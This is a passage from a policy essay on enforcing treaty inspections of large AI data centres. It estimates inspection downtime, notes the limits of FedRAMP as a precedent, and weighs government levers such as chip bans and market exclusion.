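Treaty inspections might not disrupt a large site much either. Suppose inspectors examine 299 servers with eight accelerators each, and every server is out of use for a full day. The site loses about 57,000 accelerator-hours. If it has 100,000 accelerators, that is less than 0.03 percent of the roughly 218 million accelerator-hours available in a quarter. A hyperscaler is therefore much more likely to object to inspection because of secrets than because of time or money, and practice with inspections does less to solve that problem.

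Companies have also adapted to repeated rule changes, including the inbox test. But the figures include only certified providers, which decided FedRAMP was worth the trouble. They leave out companies that never applied or have left because they found it too expensive or intrusive. A treaty would have to cover every large operator, including the reluctant ones.

The strongest reply is that governments could penalize companies that refuse inspection. US companies have accepted much greater disruption than an inspection would cause when their government gave them no choice. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. To enforce inspection, governments could allow new accelerators only at inspected sites, or exclude uninspected cloud companies from their markets.

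A ban on new chips would work slowly. At the failure rate of about 0.45 percent a year mentioned earlier, about 98 percent of a site's accelerators would still work after four years without replacements. The company would suffer mainly because its competitors were buying faster chips. Google and Amazon design some of their own accelerators, so the ban would have to cover chip factories as well as sellers such as Nvidia.

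If this pressure worked, the companies would accept inspection for much the same reason they accept FedRAMP: they would lose something valuable by refusing. But the decision would then rest mostly with governments. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and that he told reporters "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". But the accord's text allows that it may make sense to turn the voluntary steps into law over time. Until a government is willing to make such steps law at home, it is unlikely to force its companies to admit another country's inspectors.
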